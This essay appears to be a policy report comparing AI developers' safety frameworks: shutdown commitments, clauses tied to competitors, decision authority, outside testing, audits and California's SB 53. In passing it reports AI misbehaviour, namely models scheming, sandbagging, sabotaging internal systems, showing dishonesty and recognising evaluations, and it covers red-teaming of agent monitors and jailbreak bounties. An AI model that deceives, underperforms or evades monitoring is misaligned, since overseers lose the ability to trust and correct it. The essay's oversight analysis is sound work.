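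xAI's sentence commits it to very little. It "may" shut the system down, "temporarily", if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A company is always free to switch off its own system, so xAI has promised nothing that it could not do without a framework. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave xAI 50% on this point, level with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which seems generous.

Magic and Nvidia commit to stopping development of a dangerous model but not to withholding its release. Stopping development will usually prevent a release as well, but not if the developer discovers the danger after training. Amazon and Naver, by contrast, could keep training a dangerous model as long as they did not release it, so the model could still be stolen or cause accidents inside the company.

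### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's commitments to delay are firm only in certain competitive situations, and other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI has a comparable clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

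Anthropic has since made competition central to its policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, it thinks developers probably need security at about RAND's level 4, but says it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations by itself. It does promise some safeguards regardless of what its rivals do, including its current protections against chemical and biological misuse.

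Anthropic commits to delaying development and release in two scenarios. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are, as far as it can tell, at least as good as theirs.

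Both commitments stop applying if even one careless rival is close behind, which is probably the situation people worry about most. "Highly capable" covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so neither commitment would apply to a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but an outsider could not show that it had failed to do so.

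The case for such clauses is that a developer can't control the total risk by itself. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. The world may then end up less safe than if the careful company had continued.

Stelling and colleagues object that these clauses tie safeguards to what the industry does rather than to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose three companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and one drops to 90% to save money. If the others may match the weakest, they can do the same, and the next cut starts from 90%. Each cut adds little risk compared with what rivals are already doing, but total risk keeps rising. A rule that a company must always stay stricter than its weakest rival would slow the decline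 in safeguards without preventing it.

Which side is right depends partly on the type of risk. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, one company's strict refusals may achieve little. But each developer adds its own risk of accidents. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. Removing one developer's risk lowers that to 3.9%, so the carelessness of the other four is a poor reason for the fifth to relax. The argument about substitutes therefore supports weaker refusals much better than it supports weaker protection against loss of control.

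Anthropic's argument about influence could still apply to loss of control, but it is hard to check because it requires evidence that Anthropic makes its rivals safer by staying at the frontier, and that this benefit outweighs the risk from its own models. If Anthropic relies on such comparisons to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a report covering its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its own efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. It may redact parts of the report, and it admits that it often won't know which competitive scenario it is in.

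## Who decides, and who outside the company can check

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must normally both approve a new model. The Future of Life Institute reports that, under version 3.2 of the company's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body separate from the board) must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends largely on a comparison with rivals. This adds a check on the kind of argument that outsiders find hardest to test.

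Outsiders can predict a developer's behaviour better if they know who decides which safeguards are "sufficient" and whether anyone can object. Decision authority, the power to approve, delay or stop a model, is also fairly easy to describe, often with just a job title.

### Four jobs

Suppose a company's testers find, three weeks before a launch, that the new model helps novices with most steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Someone has to assess how much risk remains once the safeguards are working, and someone has to decide whether to launch. Someone else may have the power to overrule that decision, and an auditor may check months later whether the company followed its own rules.

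One person could do all four jobs, but then one person's mistake, or one person's bonus, could settle the matter.

The table shows who does each job. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI come from the Future of Life Institute, and those for Meta come from version 2 of its framework. The entries for the other seven companies and the governance scores come from Stelling and colleagues, who read texts from 2025 or earlier. Those seven companies may have changed their arrangements since. "Not named" means that the assessors found no specific office or body, and a dash means that they do not mention one.

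| Developer and version | Governance score | Assesses | Decides | Can overrule | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.2 (April 2026) | 49% | Authors of its risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | Outside reviewer, on procedure only |
| G42 (February 2025) | 38% | – | Frontier AI Governance Board | – | Internal and outside auditors |
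| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | 35% | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Outside auditors, on security only |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | 25% | – | Designated senior executives | – | Internal auditors |
| Nvidia (2025) | 23% | Risk management teams | – | – | – |
| Amazon (February 2025) | 21% | Evaluation team | Senior leadership (implied) | – | – |
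| Naver (2024) | 18% | Risk management working group | Board or its risk management committee | – | – |
| xAI (August 2025, since replaced) | 16% | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | 15% | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | Board, in general terms | Internal governance function |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | 12% | Not named | "Appropriate governance function" | Not named | Not named |
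| Magic (2024) | 10% | An internal team | – | – | – |
| Cohere (February 2025) | 7% | – | Chief scientist | – | – |

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI separates advice, decision and oversight more clearly than any other developer. Its staff compile test results in one report and describe the planned safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews both and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% each for the advisory group and board oversight.

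The weak point is that OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without consulting it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing leadership's power to override the group. But a group with a veto would be making the decision, and OpenAI would then need someone else to challenge that decision. OpenAI could instead promise to disclose every case in which its leadership went against the advice, a smaller change that might do more for outsiders. It already commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, and employees can see summaries of the group's recommendations, but neither clearly covers an override.

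Anthropic relies more heavily on one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI, the company committed to appointing one in the first version of its policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. No other developer scored above 25% for having an executive in charge of risk. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them, and an officer who does both would have to challenge their own decisions.

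Staff therefore need a way to report concerns without going through the officer, and Anthropic provides one. They can report a breach anonymously, at least one of the possible recipients is an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. Meta also plans to accept anonymous reports and protect the people who make them. But every report will ultimately reach Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who believed the last two had wrongly approved a model would be complaining partly to them.

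Anthropic's board and Trust receive each decision and the risk report behind it. The Future of Life Institute could not tell whether the board and Trust can veto a decision that does not depend on a comparison with rivals. If they can't, they are mostly just informed of such decisions.

### Named and unnamed deciders elsewhere

Google DeepMind's governance score is less than a third of G42's. Google DeepMind's current framework allows an external release once the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. An earlier version named three councils, so readers had a better idea of who that might be. Nobody outside the company can now tell which body could stop a launch that senior executives wanted, though the company mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and may well have a careful process.

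G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product or research team or has an obvious reason to hurry a launch. The board receives detailed test results at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for this committee, and no other developer scored above 25%. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so the high score is not very surprising, but anyone can check that the board's four members are listed.

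Amazon's arrangement is more mixed. When a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. The senior vice-president presumably wants to launch the model, while the other two have more reason to worry about the risks. Amazon's decisions would be easier to predict if it specified what happens when the three disagree.

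At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. This earned Naver 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI, where executives decide first and the board can correct them. No higher body in the company can correct a mistake by Naver's board. The board also depends on what staff tell it, and Naver scored only 10% for regular reports to senior management and the board. Naver has no capability thresholds, so outsiders can't tell which test results should reach the board.

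Microsoft gives authority over risk to designated senior executives, and it scored highest, at 75%, for making clear who is responsible for a risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though Stelling and colleagues found that officer's duties unclear. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. But Cohere scored only 10% for explaining how it makes decisions, so readers do not know what the chief scientist has to consider.

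xAI had the opposite problem in August 2025. It published numerical conditions for releasing a model but named nobody to apply them. It mentioned "risk owners" without identifying them, and added that the benefits of a release "may outweigh" the risks that a benchmark identified. An unnamed person could therefore set the numbers aside. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above its own limit, readers of the framework had no way of knowing who had made that choice.

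#### Meta's two officers

Meta's 15% is probably out of date. In version 2 of its framework, Meta named the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people responsible, and listed this among the main changes. Together they decide how dangerous a model is before safeguards are applied, and they also confirm each update to the framework.

The new text is still inconsistent about who must approve a deployment. One passage allows either officer to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. This would matter if the two disagreed, and the director is not in a strong position to object because the Chief AI Officer is the director's supervisor. Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", but Meta does not specify whether the board can stop a release.

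Outsiders can at least compare these roles with what happened in practice. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* identifies the same two officers as the key decision-makers on the model's risk rating and describes their consultations with the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. If the model later caused serious harm, the public would know whose judgement to question, which would have been much harder to tell under Google DeepMind's wording.

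#### What the governance scores leave out

Governance scores are only a rough guide to who decides, because they also cover how a company treats risk from day to day. A developer can score fairly well without naming a decision-maker. Nvidia, the clearest example, got 75% both for regular safety drills and for building risk awareness into its engineers' daily work. Its risk management teams have the "authority and expertise to intervene", but Nvidia does not say who is on them or whether they can stop a launch.

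Governance has a median score of 20% and a peer ceiling of 75%, the highest ceiling of any part of SaferAI's assessment. A company at that ceiling would combine arrangements that already appear in developers' frameworks: OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, G42's risk committee and outside audits, Anthropic's risk officer and Trust, and Microsoft's internal audit. Two of these come from G42, a late adopter much smaller than Google.

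### What an outside reviewer can look at

Even a well-designed chain of command consists mainly of people the developer pays. Outsiders can add several kinds of checks, which are useful for answering different questions.

In the example of the model that helps novices, an outside tester could give the model new laboratory tasks and measure how much it helps. Another specialist could try to defeat the safeguards. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right officer signed the decision. A reviewer of the risk argument would assess whether this evidence supports the conclusion that the launch is safe.

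A company can pass the audit and still be wrong about the risk, for example because its threshold is too high.

#### Testing the model

Developers promise little about outside testing, although some do a lot of it. Stelling and colleagues gave no developer more than 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its test methods. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat their tests, but both companies can still choose whether to involve outsiders.

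OpenAI had five organisations test GPT-5.5 before release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Apollo Research looked for scheming and deliberate underperformance, SecureBio tested biology, and Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both biology and hacking. Google DeepMind used three outside testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its framework, Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate". It worked with eight organisations on Muse Spark, although some of them helped to design and interpret tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 lists one outside tester, the UK institute. xAI did not specify any outside testing for Grok 4.1.

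These developers could therefore cut back sharply without breaking their frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice limits that freedom for its signatories, who must have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk unless they have shown a model to be comparably safe or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Meta has not signed, so its commitment still applies only "where appropriate."

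The number of testers is also a poor measure of how much they could find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Institute that the longest continuous access they gave any outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI offered versions of the model without refusal training, while Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters. Refusals learned in training are harder to remove than filters and can remain after the filters are off, so OpenAI's testers probably had a better chance of seeing the model's full ability.

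The timing of outside testing also matters. Outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had deployed it widely inside the company, whereas Meta's outside tests of Muse Spark ended before broad internal use. Either order is fine if the concern is public misuse, but OpenAI's outside tests ended too late to guard against the model sabotaging the company's own systems.

#### Testing the safeguards

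Only OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for outside checks on their safeguards against misuse. Both got 25% because they left the checks to their own discretion. xAI promised such checks in its draft framework but later dropped the promise.

Here too, actual testing has gone further. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished information about them, including the design of its monitoring system. Outside testers found a few ways around Muse Spark's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

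The most revealing tests may be those of the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. METR lists two from 2026. In March, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. In October, it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities, but with only one or two people working for three weeks, they probably missed some. Both companies deserve credit for allowing the tests and letting METR publicly report that it had found vulnerabilities.

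Some companies also pay rewards to people who find flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's biology test questions. Participants in both schemes must sign confidentiality agreements, so the public usually doesn't learn about the flaws they find. xAI pays for ordinary security bugs but not for flaws in how its models behave.

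#### Auditing compliance

G42 made the firmest promise to audit compliance. It committed to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", which Stelling and colleagues scored at 90%. G42 published that commitment in February 2025, so the first audit should have been due by early 2026. As Stelling and colleagues quote it, the commitment does not mention publishing the results. A private audit can help G42's managers, but outsiders can't use it to check whether G42 kept its other promises.

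Anthropic scored 75% for commissioning an outside review roughly once a year. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", a limit Anthropic kept when it rewrote the policy. OpenAI scored 50% because it requires outside validation of its security controls and provides for outside tests of its safeguards, but does not provide for an audit of whether it follows the framework as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. When Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, large developers will have to publish redacted copies of the audit reports.

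An audit limited to procedure is still useful because it can reveal that a company skipped a test, missed a deadline or let the wrong person approve a release. Auditors can find these failures without expertise in subjects such as virology.

An auditor can only check what the developer has promised, so loose wording weakens an audit as well as the promise itself. If Amazon hired an auditor, the auditor would have to decide whether Amazon's safeguards had been "appropriate", and would probably accept the company's opinion. Anthropic's newer policy raises a similar difficulty because its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". An auditor can confirm that Anthropic published and graded those goals, but missing one would not be a breach.

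Internal auditors could do some of the same work, and large companies already employ them. Yet seven of the twelve developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% for involving internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether its auditors would examine the risks or only the paperwork.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders very rarely judge a developer's whole argument that its risks are acceptable. Anthropic goes furthest in inviting this scrutiny. It "aims" to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports, which combine its evidence on capabilities, threats and safeguards. Its plan for models that reach its threshold for automating research includes a review by at least one outside party that is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested".

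Reviews of this kind have already taken place. METR published four in 2026:

| Date of review | What METR reviewed |
|---|---|
| 12 March | Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 May | Section on automated research in the February risk report |
| 20 October | Section on misalignment in the August risk report |
| 5 November | Section on automated research in the August risk report |

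METR had also reviewed a pilot sabotage report in October 2025, before Anthropic adopted the policy that introduced regular risk reports. So Anthropic has had outside reviewers check its reports for over a year, through several revisions of its policy.

The Future of Life Institute nevertheless recorded no independent review of safety evaluations for any of the nine companies in its index. This is compatible with METR's reviews because the Institute looked at each company's flagship model, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7. METR's first review of the year covered Opus 4.6, and its second covered part of a company-wide report. The difference shows how easily an outsider can miss a review that a developer arranges outside the documents for a particular model.

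METR's reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not biological weapons, which would require a different kind of expert. They appeared roughly two to three months after the company-wide reports they examined. Anthropic plans a new risk report every three to six months, so a review can come out when the next report is nearly due. In the autumn of 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 four weeks before its first review of the August report. A review published months after a report can improve the next one, but it can hardly stop a model that is already on sale.

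Speeding up the reviews would take more reviewers. Money may not be the tightest constraint, since METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. Trust could be a bigger constraint, because a useful review may require confidential evidence, and a company that shares it depends on the reviewer's security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. Incidents like these give developers a fair reason to be careful about what they share, but they don't justify withholding everything.

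### Who controls the findings

Outside reviewers are much less useful if the developer can hide what they find. Stelling and colleagues checked whether any company promised to let outside reviewers report their findings independently and without suppression. All twelve companies scored 0%, so the safety-adjacent developers and the late adopters do not differ on this point.

Under the terms OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute, outsiders can test a model once it is public and publish their results without permission. Results from before the release are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI checks its summaries with the testers for accuracy but has the final say on what appears in its own report. Google DeepMind also writes the summary and has the final say. The UK institute could publish its findings on Claude Opus 4.7 after Anthropic had reviewed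 and possibly redacted them. Meta did not specify its terms.

It is reasonable for a developer to have some control over what outside testers publish. A tester may have seen trade secrets or found a working method for making a weapon, and no company should have to let anyone publish either. A developer could still promise to remove only such details, to let the tester disclose that something was removed, and never to block a conclusion because it was unwelcome. Meta promises to explain redactions in its own reports, and extending that promise to outsiders' reports would take very little effort.

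Money can influence findings too. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind pays for testers' time. Both say that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct pressure, but a tester who hopes for more work still has a reason to soften criticism. Government institutes and METR, which OpenAI lists as having no financial ties to it, are in a better position to criticize freely.

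Governments can also learn things that the public cannot. Some findings by the British and American institutes stay private because the institutes themselves prefer that. G42 and Anthropic each scored 90% for specifying what they would share with governments and other companies. G42 promised the government of the United Arab Emirates more detail than it gives the public. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its basic standard. OpenAI scored 10% because it did not specify what it would share, although it had given both institutes early access to GPT-5.5.

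#### Apollo Research and Muse Spark

Apollo Research's work on Muse Spark is a good test of how much an outside finding can achieve without any promise of independence. Apollo found that the model recognised evaluations unusually often, which was awkward for Meta because it cast doubt on other test results. Meta still put the finding in the opening summary of its report.

Meta then ran its own investigation and found that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch, and most came from outside organisations whose published materials the model might have seen in training. Meta concluded that the problem needed more research but did not undermine its overall assessment.

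That conclusion may be right, and 3 out of 20 is more useful than a general reassurance. But Meta, which wanted to launch the model, decided how much Apollo's warning mattered. Apollo had tested the model but had not judged Meta's risk argument as a whole, and Meta's framework did not require anyone outside the company to do so.

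## Limited capacity, minimal compliance and other explanations

Few developers promise never to suppress outside reviewers' conclusions, although keeping that promise would cost almost nothing. Few promise yearly trials with human volunteers either, but those would require laboratories, specialists and a good deal of money, so the two promises are probably rare for different reasons.

A gap in a framework is a capacity shortfall if the developer lacks the staff, money, computing power or knowledge to promise more. It is minimal compliance by design if the developer could have promised more but chose the least that would count as meeting the pledge or the law.

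The text of a framework rarely shows which of these explanations applies. Magic and Nvidia both leave out elicitation, for example, although Magic is a small start-up and Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world. Knowing a company's wealth helps, but a rich company can still lack the right specialist, and a poor one may be content to promise little.

### Where the distinction comes from

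Scholars of international treaties had a similar debate in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, and that more often the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes time.

One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and requires members to report their annual consumption of them. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully complied with the reporting rule. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help. The example also shows that a short promise, such as one to report a few figures, can be hard to keep.

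Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments may comply mainly because they promise so little. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

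They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

This objection applies even more strongly to safety frameworks, because a developer chooses its own commitments, whereas governments have to negotiate a treaty with each other. A developer that has kept every promise may have promised only what it was already doing. Amazon's detailed security commitments, for instance, are probably shallow in this sense.

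In *Institutionalized Organizations*, an older work in the sociology of organisations, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, whether or not the policies improve the work. Such policies often fit the daily work badly, so organisations keep the two separate by making goals vague and avoiding inspection. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

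On this view, companies in one industry should have similar policies on paper but different practices. Safety frameworks seem to fit this description, since all twelve cover accountability and future updates. But Meyer and Rowan do not regard the arrangement as fraud. Staff may work in good faith under official rules that don't suit the job, and boards and government agencies often prefer not to look too closely. A vague framework may therefore come from a policy team that copied the usual headings without anyone planning to promise as little as possible. It still counts as minimal compliance if the company could have promised more, though "design" may suggest more planning than took place.

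### What each explanation predicts

If limited capacity explains the gaps, they should be in items that take money or expertise, at companies short of both, and they should shrink when those companies get help. If companies are choosing to promise little, there should also be gaps in items that take little money or expertise, and at wealthy companies. Some companies should also delete detail they had already written, which a lack of expertise would not explain.

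A commitment counts as low-effort only if it is easy to keep as well as to write. Naver needed only a sentence to say that it aims to test its systems every three months, but the tests take staff and computing power. Naming the person who can stop a launch takes little effort on both counts.

The table gives one provision for each combination of cost and wealth. The wording for Microsoft, Cohere and Magic comes from the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored.

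| | Well-funded developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap item:** saying who decides | Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026): an "appropriate governance function" | Cohere (February 2025): the chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist |
| **Costly item:** testing a model's full ability | Microsoft (February 2025): tests at least every six months, with fine-tuning and tools | Magic (2024): an internal team will develop tests that can give early warnings, with no commitment on elicitation |

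A lack of resources is unlikely to explain Google DeepMind's gap, because naming a committee takes one line and an earlier version of its framework named three. Magic's gap could mean either that the company can't afford thorough testing or that it would rather not commit to it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we initially think a developer is equally likely to be short of capacity or to be minimising its promises. A developer short of capacity would leave out an item that takes many resources 80% of the time, and a minimising one would leave it out 90% of the time. If that item is missing, the probability of minimising rises only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the figures for an item that takes few resources are 20% and 80%. If that item is missing, the probability rises from 50% to 80%. Gaps in items that take few resources are therefore much better evidence about motives, even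 at small companies.

Choosing other provisions for the table could easily give a different picture. If Nvidia replaced Microsoft in the costly row, its silence on elicitation would look like a choice. In the cheap row, Cohere scored 0% for protecting staff who report problems, while G42 scored 90% and Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. A small company might not have thought of such a policy, but a lack of money would hardly explain its absence.

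A company's wealth is only a rough guide to its capacity. A huge company may give its framework to three overworked people who can't do more. But the company chose how many people to hire, so it is responsible for that limit.

### Known practices and missing methods

Stelling and colleagues suggest another way to separate the causes. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers only need to adopt them. But analysing the risk from a frontier model may require methods that nobody has invented yet. If so, weak governance is mostly a failure to adopt known practices, while weak risk analysis reflects a lack of knowledge that all developers share and no single company could fix by spending more.

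Their evidence is the gap between the median score and the peer ceiling. The last column below shows the gap between that ceiling and a perfect score.

| Dimension | Median | Points to gain by copying the best peers | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 55 | 25 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 33 | 46 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 31 | 53 |
| Risk analysis | 17% | 22 | 61 |

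The pattern fits the argument well. A typical developer could nearly quadruple its governance score by copying its peers, but in risk analysis even a developer that copied them perfectly would earn less than half the points.

#### Can any developer adopt good governance?

The peer ceiling shows that, for each criterion, at least one developer was willing to write a fairly good provision, but not that every developer could. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that lead in model capabilities. Eight of these criteria concern governance and only one concerns risk analysis, which supports the idea that governance provisions are easier to borrow.

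But most of these companies are not poor. One of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia has the sole top score on ten of the 16 criteria, and G42 has it on three. Cohere leads on ranking risks by likelihood and severity, Magic and G42 tie on another criterion, and Amazon, Nvidia and G42 tie on the last. On three of the 16, the top score was only 10%. The count is therefore good evidence that companies behind the frontier can write strong provisions, but weak evidence that small companies can.

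Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company with weaker models may face less pressure to keep its promises, which makes it easier to publish ambitious ones.

It is also hard to explain why Microsoft and Amazon, which have run large corporate risk departments for years, scored only 25% and 21% on governance, while Anthropic, a much younger company, scored 49%. If developers could simply borrow governance from ordinary corporate life, the older companies should lead. Perhaps frontier AI needs different arrangements, or perhaps these companies did not bother to extend the ones they had. The second explanation seems more likely for simple items, such as having the general counsel sit on a risk committee, as G42's does, since nothing about AI prevents this.

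#### Does risk analysis really need new methods?

Meeting some of the criteria does take capacity. Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the maximum risk they will accept as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Any developer could write down such a limit, but showing that a particular model meets it is much harder, and a careful company might not want to commit to a limit when it can't measure the risk.

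Other criteria in the same dimension need no new science. A developer could ask regulators or the public how much risk is acceptable, but the highest score for doing so was Google DeepMind's 10%. A developer could also commit clearly to stopping development when its safeguards fall short, but the highest score for that was 50%. Even the best scores in risk analysis are therefore low partly because nobody knows how to meet some of the criteria and partly because no developer wanted to commit to others.

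The argument that developers lack methods is stronger for individual criteria than for whole dimensions. Even in risk analysis, copying the wording of the best peers would raise a developer's score from 17% to 39%, so a lack of methods can't explain most of the difference between a typical framework and the best available wording.

### Other reasons for vague wording

Some frameworks may be vague for reasons other than a lack of means or a wish to promise little. A company whose models are well behind the frontier could reasonably think it doesn't need detailed plans for dangers its models can't yet cause. But it should then be willing to say how capable a model would have to be before it wrote those plans. That promise is easy to make, so being behind the frontier doesn't excuse leaving it out.

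A company may also sincerely doubt that a risk is real. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control. It says that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". One can disagree with Cohere about this and still accept that it is a reason. Most developers offer less. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying the risks they left out, and five of the twelve scored 0%. (Cohere got 10%, which seems a bit harsh.)

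A developer's practice may also be better than its text, as it often is with outside testing. But this mostly leaves open why the developer doesn't promise to continue work it already does, since describing that work would take little effort. Presumably the company wants to be free to stop, or its lawyers are worried.

#### The value of flexibility

Wanting to be free to change course can be reasonable. Chayes and Chayes give several reasons for preferring general wording. Drafters can't foresee every case, and detailed rules create loopholes, as in the US tax code. The North Atlantic Treaty has lasted for decades although its members promise in very general terms to maintain their capacity to resist attack.

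They add the important condition that there be some confidence in whoever applies the rule. Treaty members can dispute each other's interpretations, whereas a developer mostly interprets its own framework. The need for flexibility also justifies some gaps much better than others. Test methods change every few months, so it makes sense not to commit to them for years. The person who approves a launch changes far less often, and a company can quickly update a job title in its framework.

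A vague first version may also be a sensible start. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer only required countries to cooperate on research and related matters. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required its members to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out those chemicals by the same date. If AI developers are following the same path, their frameworks should become more specific as they learn.

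Some revisions have gone the other way, and a company may have good reasons for that too, such as finding that a threshold measured the wrong thing. Outsiders can judge such a change only if the company explains it. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but found no clear justification for some of the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025. An explanation doesn't make a weaker promise stronger, but it helps readers tell whether the company learned something or just wanted to escape the commitment.

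### What fines do to wording

California's SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to be vague. It requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks but, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prescribes no particular standards for those frameworks. Developers must describe their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance, but they decide what to promise on each.

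Suppose one developer promises to withhold a model until fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass its refusals succeed, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". Both then release models on which 3% of attempts succeed. Although the danger is the same, the first developer has broken its framework and could face a fine, while the second can argue that 3% was appropriate.

In the treaty model of Downs and colleagues, the parties agree on the terms together, so stronger punishment lets them sustain deeper commitments. But in California, the company that would pay the fine also writes the terms. A larger fine could lead to shallower promises, unless the law also set a minimum for what companies must promise, as the EU's Code of Practice does for its signatories.

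#### How large is the incentive?

The fine of up to $1 million per violation is small, and legislators had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. If a precise promise carried a 5% chance of one maximum fine each year, its expected cost would be $50,000 a year, much less than a safety researcher's salary. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) also warns that the amount may be trivial for these companies.

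Lawyers may worry more about the other consequences of a broken promise. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports the view that consumers could use companies' disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices. Several violations could also bring several fines. Even so, bad publicity would probably hurt a company with billions in revenue more than the fines would.

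The law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This may discourage developers from removing detail, but it could also make a cautious company reluctant to add a precise promise that it might later have to retract in public.

#### Evidence for and against an effect

The dates rule out fines as the main cause of most of the vague wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* records that the bill became law on 29 September 2025. By then all twelve developers had published frameworks, and xAI and Google DeepMind had made their 2025 revisions. Companies could have expected the law once a senator introduced the bill in January 2025, but Magic and Naver published their frameworks before that, in 2024.

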